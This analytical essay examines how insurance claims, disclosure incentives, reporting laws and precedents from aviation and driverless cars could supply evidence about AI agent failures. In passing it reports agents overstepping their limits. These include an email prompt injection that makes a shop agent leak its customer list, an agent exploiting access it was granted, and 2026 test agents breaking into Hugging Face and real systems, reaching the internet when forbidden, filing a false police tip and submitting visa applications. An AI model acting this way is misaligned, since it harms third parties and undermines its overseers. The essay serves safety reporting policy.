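Insurance claims should be good evidence about agent failures. A company can report an incident in a survey without knowing what caused it or what it cost. To get its insurer to pay, it usually has to establish both, and the insurer has a financial reason to check. The insurer also knows how many companies it covers, including those that had no loss, so it has the denominator needed to calculate a loss rate, which public incident catalogues lack.

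Insurance claims have so far yielded very little evidence about agent failures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to price insurance for agents and tested it largely on simulated losses, because histories of settled agent claims did not yet exist. The Lloyd's Market Association had no claims data to analyse, so it surveyed its members, who work in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, about AI losses in 2025.

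### How the agent disappears from a claim

Suppose an email with hidden instructions hijacks the shoe shop's agent, which sends the customer list to an outside address. The shop spends £60,000 on lawyers, investigators and letters to customers. Its cyber policy has a £10,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. A claim might then go like this:

1. **Notification.** The manager tells the insurer that someone stole customer data by email. The manager may not know that the agent sent it.
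2. **Investigation.** The insurer hires a specialist, who finds that the list left through the customer-service account. If the shop deletes its traces after 30 days, the specialist may be unable to tell whether an employee or the agent sent it.
3. **Cause code.** A claims handler picks a cause from a fixed list, perhaps "phishing" or "data breach". If the list has no entry for agents, the agent's role drops out of the database here, even if the specialist described it in full.
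4. **Payment.** The insurer pays £50,000.

An analyst who later searches the database will find a £50,000 phishing claim. The specialist's report may still mention the agent, so the insurer could recover the information by rereading its files. This would once have been very laborious, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that language models are good at turning free text into structured data. Rereading can't help if the investigator never learned that an agent was involved. Li's article for actuaries, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes two reported incidents in which it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

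Agent losses also fall under several kinds of insurance, which different teams often handle. The first two examples below are hypothetical cases from Li, and the third is invented.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | A loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and outages | An agent leaks login details while using an outside service |
| Professional liability | Clients' losses from faulty work | An agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person |
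| General liability | Injury, property damage and some advertising offences | An agent gives a warehouse machine a bad instruction, and someone gets hurt |
| Directors' liability | Claims against a company's managers | Shareholders sue over misleading statements about AI |

One event can fall under two types of insurance. In another of Li's examples, two agents exchange information while working together, and one reveals which clients its owner is working for. Li assigns that loss to both professional liability and cyber insurance.

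Cyber policies are especially poorly suited to overreach. Most of them require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes an agent that a company lets into its network to fix weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data, with no attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at first. If cyber insurers pay for hijackings more readily than for overreach, their claims will overstate hijacking's share of agent failures.

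The cause of a failure may remain unsettled even after a thorough investigation. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which a business blames the agent's developer and the developer replies that the business gave the agent too much access. If their insurers split the bill to avoid a trial, the claim can close without anyone deciding which side was right.

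### What Allianz found in its claims

*Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments* (November 2026), from Allianz Commercial, the business insurance arm of the German group Allianz, describes a mismatch between what companies fear and what they claim for. AI rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks, but it would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data, according to a copy of the press release on LiveNews.co.nz (*Allianz*, 2026).

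Allianz thinks that many AI losses are hidden under other labels. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track claims that AI caused. Employees also use AI tools without approval or documentation, which leaves an investigator little to find. Allianz sorts AI losses into four types:

| Type | AI's part in the loss | Example |
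|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system's action or output causes the harm | A driver-assistance system allegedly failed to detect a vehicle in a truck's blind spot |
| AI-related | AI matters, but the loss comes from a wider business or legal problem | Shareholders sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do |
| AI-accelerated | AI helps someone commit a crime or do it on a larger scale | A deepfake video call cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million |
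| AI-dependency | Something else causes the event, and reliance on AI makes it worse | An outage disabled a retailer's AI stock planning, and its warehouses went back to paper |

None of these examples is an agent failure in ordinary office work. If an agent misbehaved, the loss would be classed as direct. If an agent was hijacked, the loss could be classed as direct, because the agent's action did the damage, or as AI-accelerated, because a criminal was behind it. Counting agent failures would therefore require an additional label within the four types.

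The claims that Allianz describes as worth millions of euros include vehicle accidents and shareholder lawsuits. US investors filed 22 AI-related class actions in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. This litigation is increasing, but it doesn't necessarily reflect agent failures, because a company can overstate its AI without running any agents.

There may be many hidden AI losses, or there may not be many losses yet. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed cases "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but nobody can estimate the number of hidden losses from the confirmed ones, and an insurer benefits when customers think a risk is large. The press release also cites 453 incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded in 2025, up from 179 in 2023. Like other counts of published incidents, those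 totals rise when people report more.

Some losses would stay hidden even with better labels. Allianz's *AI Risk*, an article on the insurer's website, describes cases where AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. For example, a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Agent failures should be easier to identify, as long as the company using the agent keeps its traces.

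Hinton reports that Allianz is building a framework to track AI claims by cause of loss and wants it to cover every kind of policy. This would help a great deal, because AI losses could be tracked regardless of which policy paid. The early trend would be misleading, however, because the number of claims under a new code rises from zero when claims handlers start using it, whether or not the losses have become more common.

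### Losses that never become claims

Even perfect coding would cover only losses that reach an insurer. A near miss costs nothing, so there is nothing to claim. Above zero, Xu and colleagues use the standard formula, leaving aside any share of the loss that the contract assigns to the policyholder:

payment = min(max(loss − deductible, 0), limit),

where the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of £10,000 and a limit of £1 million, the results are:

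| Loss | Insurer pays |
|---|---|
| £6,000 | Nothing |
| £60,000 | £50,000 |
| £3 million | £1 million |

A company has no reason to claim for the £6,000 loss. The payment record understates the £3 million loss by two-thirds, unless the insurer also recorded the full amount.

Many small failures can leave no record in claims data. If a policy has a £10,000 deductible per loss and an agent makes 40 mistakes that cost £9,000 each, the company loses £360,000 and may not be able to claim anything. But many policies combine related errors into a single loss. If all 40 mistakes came from one faulty instruction, the insurer might pay £350,000, and the failures would appear in the data as one claim instead of none. Trout and colleagues note that courts already struggle to decide what makes errors "related", and that the usual tests of time and physical closeness work poorly for software.

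Most agent failures seem to cost far less than any deductible. If only hard-to-reverse damage led to claims, insurers would hear of fewer than one in 1,000 of the coding breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found. But failures by coding agents that send no payments may cost unusually little.

### Exclusions and their effect on the data

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Without one, a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI losses, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues put over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in this group as of March 2026. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells agent insurance and would gain if companies stopped relying on silent cover.)

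The Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that many US insurers use. Since January 2026, it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. The last category includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

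These forms define generative AI as a model that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code. Trout and colleagues observe that this definition covers both a simple text generator and an agent that acts for hours. A count of losses excluded under the forms would therefore combine agent failures with losses from other generative AI.

These three forms probably remove few agent losses from the claims record. General liability policies mainly cover physical harm, and their standard wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so a deleted database would seldom have led to a successful claim anyway. Exclusions in professional liability matter more. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 insurers in that market moved from policies that did not mention AI to policies with either explicit cover or absolute exclusions.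 W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own exclusions.

Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were instead generally clarifying how their existing policy wording applies to AI. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident triggered by an AI system. This is good for policyholders, but it leaves agent losses mixed in with other cyber losses. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for events in which a single model causes losses at many companies.

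Policy exclusions can make agents look safer than they are. Suppose an insurer pays 40 claims for AI agent failures in one year, then adds an exclusion that would have ruled out 30 of them. If the same failures occur the next year, the insurer pays only 10 claims.

Exclusions could also, in principle, improve the data. To refuse a claim under an exclusion, an insurer has to establish that generative AI caused the loss, so the file on a refused claim might contain a clearer finding about the agent than the file on a paid one. But researchers would need insurers to count refused claims as well as paid ones, and companies that fear losing their cover would have a reason to leave the agent out of their account of the loss.

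### Specialist cover for agents

Some insurers now sell policies that name AI failures. Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re's aiSure cover risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched insurance specifically for agents in July 2025, together with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and audits against it. Separate AI policies have limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, who concede that the products are expensive and often narrow.

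Claims on specialist policies, which cover only AI failures, are already identified as AI-related. Specialist insurers can also collect information before anything goes wrong. To certify an agent under AIUC-1, a company has to pass outside tests every quarter. An insurer with enough customers could compare those test results with later claims to find out whether the tests predict losses.

Insurers also have a financial reason to ask for traces. Some may want to exclude losses caused by a defect in the underlying model, because such a defect could affect all their customers. Trout and colleagues argue that without logs, an insurer often can't tell a model defect from a customer's mistake in setting up the agent, so it couldn't enforce the exclusion.

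Ordinary cyber insurers are moving in this direction. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that they are watching what agents have permission to do, what safeguards apply before a high-impact action, and how well companies monitor their agents. If insurers recorded these details for every customer, they could compare claims from companies whose agents can delete data with claims from those whose agents can't. But members of the Lloyd's Market Association said they are remote from their clients' use of AI and that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, collect little data on it.

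Without that information, the number of insured companies is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, 250 of which run agents, and receives two agent claims a year. The annual rate is 2 per 1,000 among all its customers but 8 per 1,000 among those that run agents.

Xu and colleagues propose a different unit of insurance, the monitored episode, which links one customer, one task and one trace to the assets at risk. An insurer could then calculate claims per episode. In their simulated portfolio, pricing by episode cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. But much of that improvement was built into the simulation, because they calculated the losses from the same traces and customer details that the method used to set prices. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the labelling rules are sensible but doesn't show that real losses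 would follow them.

Companies that buy specialist cover won't be typical either. Those that pass an audit may run safer agents than most. But companies that know their agents are risky have more reason to buy, an effect insurers call adverse selection. It is hard to say which effect will be larger.

### How many claims a failure rate needs

Actuaries use a traditional standard, called full credibility, to decide when an insurer has enough claims to trust its own data. A common version requires a 90% chance that the observed number of claims is within 5% of the number expected in the long run.

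If claims occur independently and the expected number is *n*, the actual number varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about √n. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The standard therefore requires

1.645 × √n ≤ 0.05 × n,

which gives

n ≥ (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

Suppose agents cause two claims per 1,000 policy-years, where a policy-year is one policy in force for one year. To collect 1,082 claims, the insurer would need 1,082 ÷ 0.002 = 541,000 policy-years. With 10,000 customers, that would take about 54 years.

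A rougher answer requires much less data:

| Precision, with 90% confidence | Claims needed | Policy-years at 2 claims per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | 1,082 | 541,000 |
| Within 10% | 271 | About 135,000 |
| Within 25% | 43 | About 22,000 |
| Within 50% | 11 | About 5,400 |

For agents, an estimate within 25% would be much better than what anyone has now. An insurer with 10,000 customers could produce one in just over two years.

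These figures cover only how often claims occur. To estimate the total cost equally well, the insurer needs 1 + CV² times as many claims, where CV is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If CV is 3, which is plausible when a few losses are enormous, meeting the 5% standard takes 10,820 claims, or 5.4 million policy-years.

Cyber insurance gives a rough idea of how many claims are available. Allianz handled around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, according to African Eye Report's *Allianz Commercial*, or about 600 a year at that pace. If agents played a part in a hypothetical 5% of them, Allianz would handle 30 agent claims a year. Reaching 43 claims would take about 17 months, and reaching 1,082 would take 36 years.

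### One model behind many policyholders

The calculation above assumes that losses at different companies are independent. This is roughly true of kitchen fires but much less true of agents, because three developers supply more than 80% of the market for models that companies build on, by Trout and colleagues' count. A single bad update could cause losses at thousands of insured companies in the same week.

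Insurers normally rely on averaging. As they add customers, good and bad luck cancel out, and the average loss per customer becomes predictable. Xu and colleagues show where this stops working. Suppose there is a chance *q* each year that a shared failure hits every customer. Let *A* be the average loss per customer in an ordinary year and *B* the average in a year with a shared failure. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

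q × (1 − q) × (B − A)²,

and adding more customers can't reduce it further.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *A* is £100, *B* is £20,000 and *q* is 2%, or one year in 50. The long-run average is then £498 per customer, and the standard deviation is about £2,800 whether the insurer has ten thousand customers or ten million.

Shared failures affect the evidence from claims as well as insurers' solvency. Over ten years, the insurer has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing one. Its data would then show a steady loss of about £100 per customer, roughly a fifth of the true average. That wrong number would look extremely precise because it came from a million customers, but the sample size for shared failures is the number of years.

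### Claims about last year's agents

Another problem with waiting for more years of data is that agents change in the meantime. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. Lawsuits often end months or years after the incident, so an insurer may settle a claim about a model that nobody uses anymore.

Pooling several years of claims can give a precise estimate of a rate that no longer applies. Suppose the claim rate halves every year, from 2 per 1,000 policy-years in the first year to 0.125 in the fifth, with the same number of policies each year. The five-year average is 0.775 per 1,000, more than six times the current rate. If the claim rate instead rose because companies gave their agents riskier work each year, the average would be too low.

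Changes of this size are believable. Trout and colleagues combined public data into one index of AI incidents and another of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. On these figures, an actuary who relied on the 2023 ratio in 2025 would have overestimated the incident rate about fivefold. The researchers warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and the indices cover chatbots and misuse as well as agents.

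### What cyber insurance data has achieved

Allianz and AIUC both expect insurers to become a leading source of evidence on AI losses, and there are good precedents. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very little accident data, yet they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues report that a later study found this estimate roughly right and a government estimate of one in 20,000 far too low. Anaesthetists and their insurers have pooled settled malpractice claims for decades to find out what goes wrong in operations. Because that project includes only cases that led to a claim, it is much better for explaining accidents than for estimating how often they happen.

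Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, because it also covers a fast-changing technology and losses that can hit many companies at once. At Travelers, about half of cyber claims involve financial fraud or business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate a real email account to redirect payments. *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the frequency of these claims rose 57% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and that their average size has grown about 30% since 2023. No public catalogue or vendor survey of agent failures provides data this specific.

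Claims can also accumulate quickly once a market exists. Allianz, a large insurer, was involved in fewer than 100 cyber claims in 2016 and more than 1,000 in 2020, according to its *Fire, natural catastrophes and faulty workmanship top causes of insurance claims*. It therefore reached about the 1,082-claim standard for cyber claims as a whole within four years. But part of the increase came from selling more cyber insurance, so the number of claims alone doesn't show how much the risk grew.

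The rest of cyber insurance's record is less encouraging. Insurers kept their cyber data to themselves for years before several large ones formed a partnership, CyberAcuView, to pool it in 2021. Policies still define "cyber event" differently. Insurers were unprepared for a surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021, and prices jumped as a result. Trout and colleagues also cite estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and that even insured businesses recover just 28% of their losses in an average breach.

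On that record, insurers will probably become the best source on the costs and causes of large agent losses, at least among their own customers. They are unlikely to be the best source on how often agents fail, because most failures cost too little to claim for. Even tracking the large losses requires a separate label for agent claims, which most insurers don't yet have. Travelers can follow email fraud from one year to the next because it counts those claims separately.

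## Why organisations report failures or stay silent

The insurer Travelers can count email fraud because its customers report their losses. An organisation that discloses an agent failure nobody else has noticed is usually harmed immediately, while much of the benefit goes to others, who can check their own agents for the same problem.

### What each party gains and loses

| Party | Possible gains from disclosing | Possible losses |
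|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Help from the vendor, an insurance payment, credit for honesty | Lawsuits, lost customers, higher premiums, a regulator's attention |
| Developer | A chance to explain the failure first, and to learn from rivals who disclose in turn | Lawsuits, investigations, details that help attackers |
| Security vendor | Publicity, if the failure was in someone else's product | Customers' trust, if the failure was its own or a client's |
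| Insurer | Better data for the whole market, if other insurers share theirs | A pricing advantage over those insurers |
| Employee | A fix for the problem, and a record of having raised it | Blame, a damaged career or the job itself |

These incentives help explain why researchers' findings outnumber real events in the Agent Incident Registry. Researchers who publish a weakness in another company's product gain a reputation, and perhaps customers, whereas a deployer that publishes its own failure may gain little and be sued.

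Insurance complicates a deployer's decision about whether to report a failure. Policies often require customers to report a possible claim promptly and not to admit liability without the insurer's consent. A company can lose its cover by waiting too long or by publishing a frank apology before calling its insurer. It is therefore often safest for the company to tell its insurer quickly and say very little to anyone else.

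Legal privilege also discourages openness. It keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court, so companies often hire outside investigators through their lawyers. Publishing the findings can forfeit this protection, and courts can also reject it. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Cautious lawyers may therefore prefer that investigators write little down, which leaves less to disclose later.

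An employee's interests can differ from the company's. For example, the person who notices that an agent deleted a database may be the one who gave it permission to do so. Staying silent also has risks, especially for senior staff. In 2022, a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation by concealing a data breach.

### A decision with invented numbers

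Suppose a company discovers that its agent sent confidential files to the wrong client. The law requires a report. Disclosure would cost the company $500,000 in legal fees, lost business and higher premiums. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and the fine for concealment is $1 million. The expected cost of silence is

0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000,

a tenth of the cost of disclosing. A company that cared only about money would say nothing. The fine is realistic: California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

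| Change | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $500,000 | Silence |
| Fine rises to $12 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | Disclosure |
| Chance of discovery rises to 60% | $600,000 | $500,000 | Disclosure |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of disclosing to $40,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | Disclosure |
| Fine of $2 million, 20% chance of discovery, and protection that cuts the cost to $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | Disclosure |

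If only one of the three factors changes, the change has to be large. The fine would have to exceed $10 million, or the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50%. Moderate changes to all three can have the same effect and are probably easier to achieve.

The calculation slightly understates the cost of silence, because a company caught hiding a failure faces the lawsuits and lost business as well as the fine. Including them raises the expected cost of silence at a 5% chance of discovery to 0.05 × $1.5 million = $75,000, which is still far less than the cost of disclosure. Disclosure becomes cheaper once the chance of discovery passes one in three.

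Many reporting duties begin only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, which gives it a reason not to look for one. Suppose a search of a company's logs costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a failure, which the company would then report at a cost of $500,000. The expected cost of searching is $20,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $70,000. If the company doesn't search, the same failure has a 5% chance of coming out, for an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $2,500. This includes no fine for concealment, because the company didn't know about the failure. The search pays for itself only if it prevents at least $67,500 of future losses. A larger fine for concealment gives companies even more reason not to search if it also applies to those that find a failure and delay reporting it.

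### The disclosures of summer 2026

Two developers faced similar choices in public. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's July report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
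| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic begins contacting the affected organisations |
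| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

OpenAI went public one day after making the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They had the affected system rebuilt and the tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. So the most harmful silence may have been inside the company, between the people who had seen the warning signs and the people who needed to know about them.

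Most of Anthropic's delay also came before it discovered the incidents. The earliest of the first three dated from April, about three months before the search, and a fourth, found in August, dated from January. Anthropic found the first three by the day after it began searching and published six days later.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted that search, and Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing it. The decision table leaves out the benefit of the search because it went to the organisations that Anthropic's models had attacked, not to OpenAI.

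OpenAI and Anthropic had different incentives to disclose. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was reconstructing the attack when OpenAI got in touch, so OpenAI's chance of being found out was much higher than the 5% in the example. Either honesty or self-interest would have led it to disclose quickly. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of willingness to disclose when doing so could harm the company, although its testing partner also knew about the incidents by 27 July, which would have made them harder to keep secret.

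### Did openness pay?

The first reactions were fairly kind. In OpenAI (2026), OpenAI's first account of the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked the company for its collaboration. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, praised Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency", according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who both called for a much fuller account. OpenAI's August report supplied many of the details, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day.

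Thirty-four days later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the non-profit's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". OpenAI's statement about what its staff saw in late May could help the plaintiffs, and that kind of risk makes lawyers nervous about publishing a candid report.

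The case also matters to deployers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the non-profit relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A deployer that admits its agent caused harm in California therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

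The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The investigation began before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The disclosure therefore can't have started the investigation, which suggests the subpoenas weren't a penalty for openness. The disclosure may still have shaped the questions.

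Walker also describes a case where failures that companies had kept private were used against one of them. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some previously undisclosed. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited that reporting when asking a court for an order against OpenAI.

The White House reacted most sharply to Anthropic's October disclosure, which included the false police tip. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report that a test model had also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, responded that immediate reporting was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate "delayed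 notification".

Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be, so the size of the fine in the decision table is unknown. The task force then held its first official meeting on 15 October without discussing new laws or rules, though one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system for AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

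Officials mostly punished failures and delays rather than disclosure itself. But the task force did not offer lighter treatment in its statement to companies that come forward. A manager at another company could reasonably, if cynically, conclude that it is safer not to look for failures, since a developer that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to admit.

### What the law requires in December 2026

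AI-specific reporting laws apply mainly to the companies that build AI systems, but general cyber and data laws apply to the organisations that deploy them, whatever software caused the incident.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Does it cover an ordinary deployer's agent failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Rarely, and in practice not before December 2027 |
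| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A safety incident | 72 hours | No; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
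| UK data protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes, if the agent leaks or destroys personal data |
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | A significant cyber incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Yes, if the disruption or loss is severe |
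| EU DORA regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Yes, if it is major |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does | Only if it is that large |

Article 73 of the AI Act formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, in the month given by the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In July 2026, the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its start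 date did not change.

But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so the most natural reading is that Article 73 has no systems to apply to until they start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

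Even then, most agent failures will fall outside Article 73. An agent that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity could trigger a report, but one that refunds the wrong shoe-shop customer or deletes a software firm's code probably couldn't, because customer service and ordinary programming are not on the list. Near misses don't count either. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* includes systems that "may cause" serious harm, but the Act's definition covers only incidents that directly or indirectly lead to it.

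California's main AI safety law also requires reports only in narrow circumstances. These include deaths or injuries from a stolen model or from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach, the best-known agent failure of 2026, injured nobody, and it is arguable whether it met the deception requirement, so the law may not have required a report.

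The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would leave the same gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of a few severe events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's breach and Anthropic's July incidents both arose in testing. The draft predates the public disclosures by a few days, so its sponsors may not have had such cases in mind.

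For deployers, the general laws matter more. If a British shoe shop's hijacked agent sends out its customer list, the shop probably has 72 hours to tell the data regulator. The report must describe what happened to the data and what the shop did about it, but it doesn't have to say that an AI agent was the cause, so regulators have the same labelling problem as insurers. If the agent instead closes a customer's account or publishes a false product description, no law in the table requires a report.

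Reporting rules cover financial firms most fully, because DORA applies to any major technology failure. These firms will seldom have to file a second report under the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they must do so only if the incident involves fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision would.

### Aviation's protected reports

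For 50 years, aviation has used the legal protection in the decision table. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain about six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding of the approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

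The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person files a report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

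In the decision table, this reduces the downside of disclosing and adds a benefit, because a pilot who reports can avoid a penalty that a silent pilot would face. People file around 100,000 reports a year, nearly all about events in which nobody was hurt. The Agent Incident Registry contains almost no events of this kind.

The reports can't yield a failure rate, and NASA tells users not to infer one from them. As with the public catalogues of AI incidents, a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the mistake has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody did. Dividing the reports by flight hours doesn't help, because the count still omits an unknown share of mistakes.

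The neutral recipient would work well for agent failures too. Engineers could report a near miss, such as an agent almost deleting a live database, without giving the account to a regulator or a customer's lawyer. The immunity would be harder to copy. A single agency licenses American pilots, so it can promise not to penalise them, but the people who run agents aren't licensed by any agency, and a regulator can't waive a customer's right to sue. Congress or a state legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the reports in court but still let them prove their case with other evidence.

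### Driverless cars and the missing miles

Crash reporting for driverless cars follows the opposite model. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under a 2025 revision, the companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. The reports are public, although companies can keep some details confidential.

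Companies that hide failures can face severe consequences. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had hit her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. California had already suspended its driverless permits, which probably hurt Cruise far more than either fine. A regulator that can stop a company from operating can discourage it from hiding failures without imposing very large fines.

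Compulsory reports still provide only a count. Turning it into a crash rate requires total mileage, which NHTSA's crash data do not include.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes how many miles its cars drive. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo calculated this figure itself, but outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, so it is much easier to trust than a developer's unsupported statement about its agents.

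The comparison with people needs a correction because human drivers don't report every crash. NHTSA researchers have estimated that about a third of injury crashes in the US are never reported to the police. Underreporting would be a bigger problem when comparing agents with office workers, since few companies log every email that an employee sends to the wrong person.

Some of this would work for agents. A rule could require companies to report a few kinds of event that are reasonably easy to recognise, such as an agent deleting live data, making an unauthorised payment or sending confidential files outside the company. It could also require them to report how many sessions their agents ran or, better, how many irreversible actions the agents took. Either count would provide the exposure figure that NHTSA's crash reports lack.

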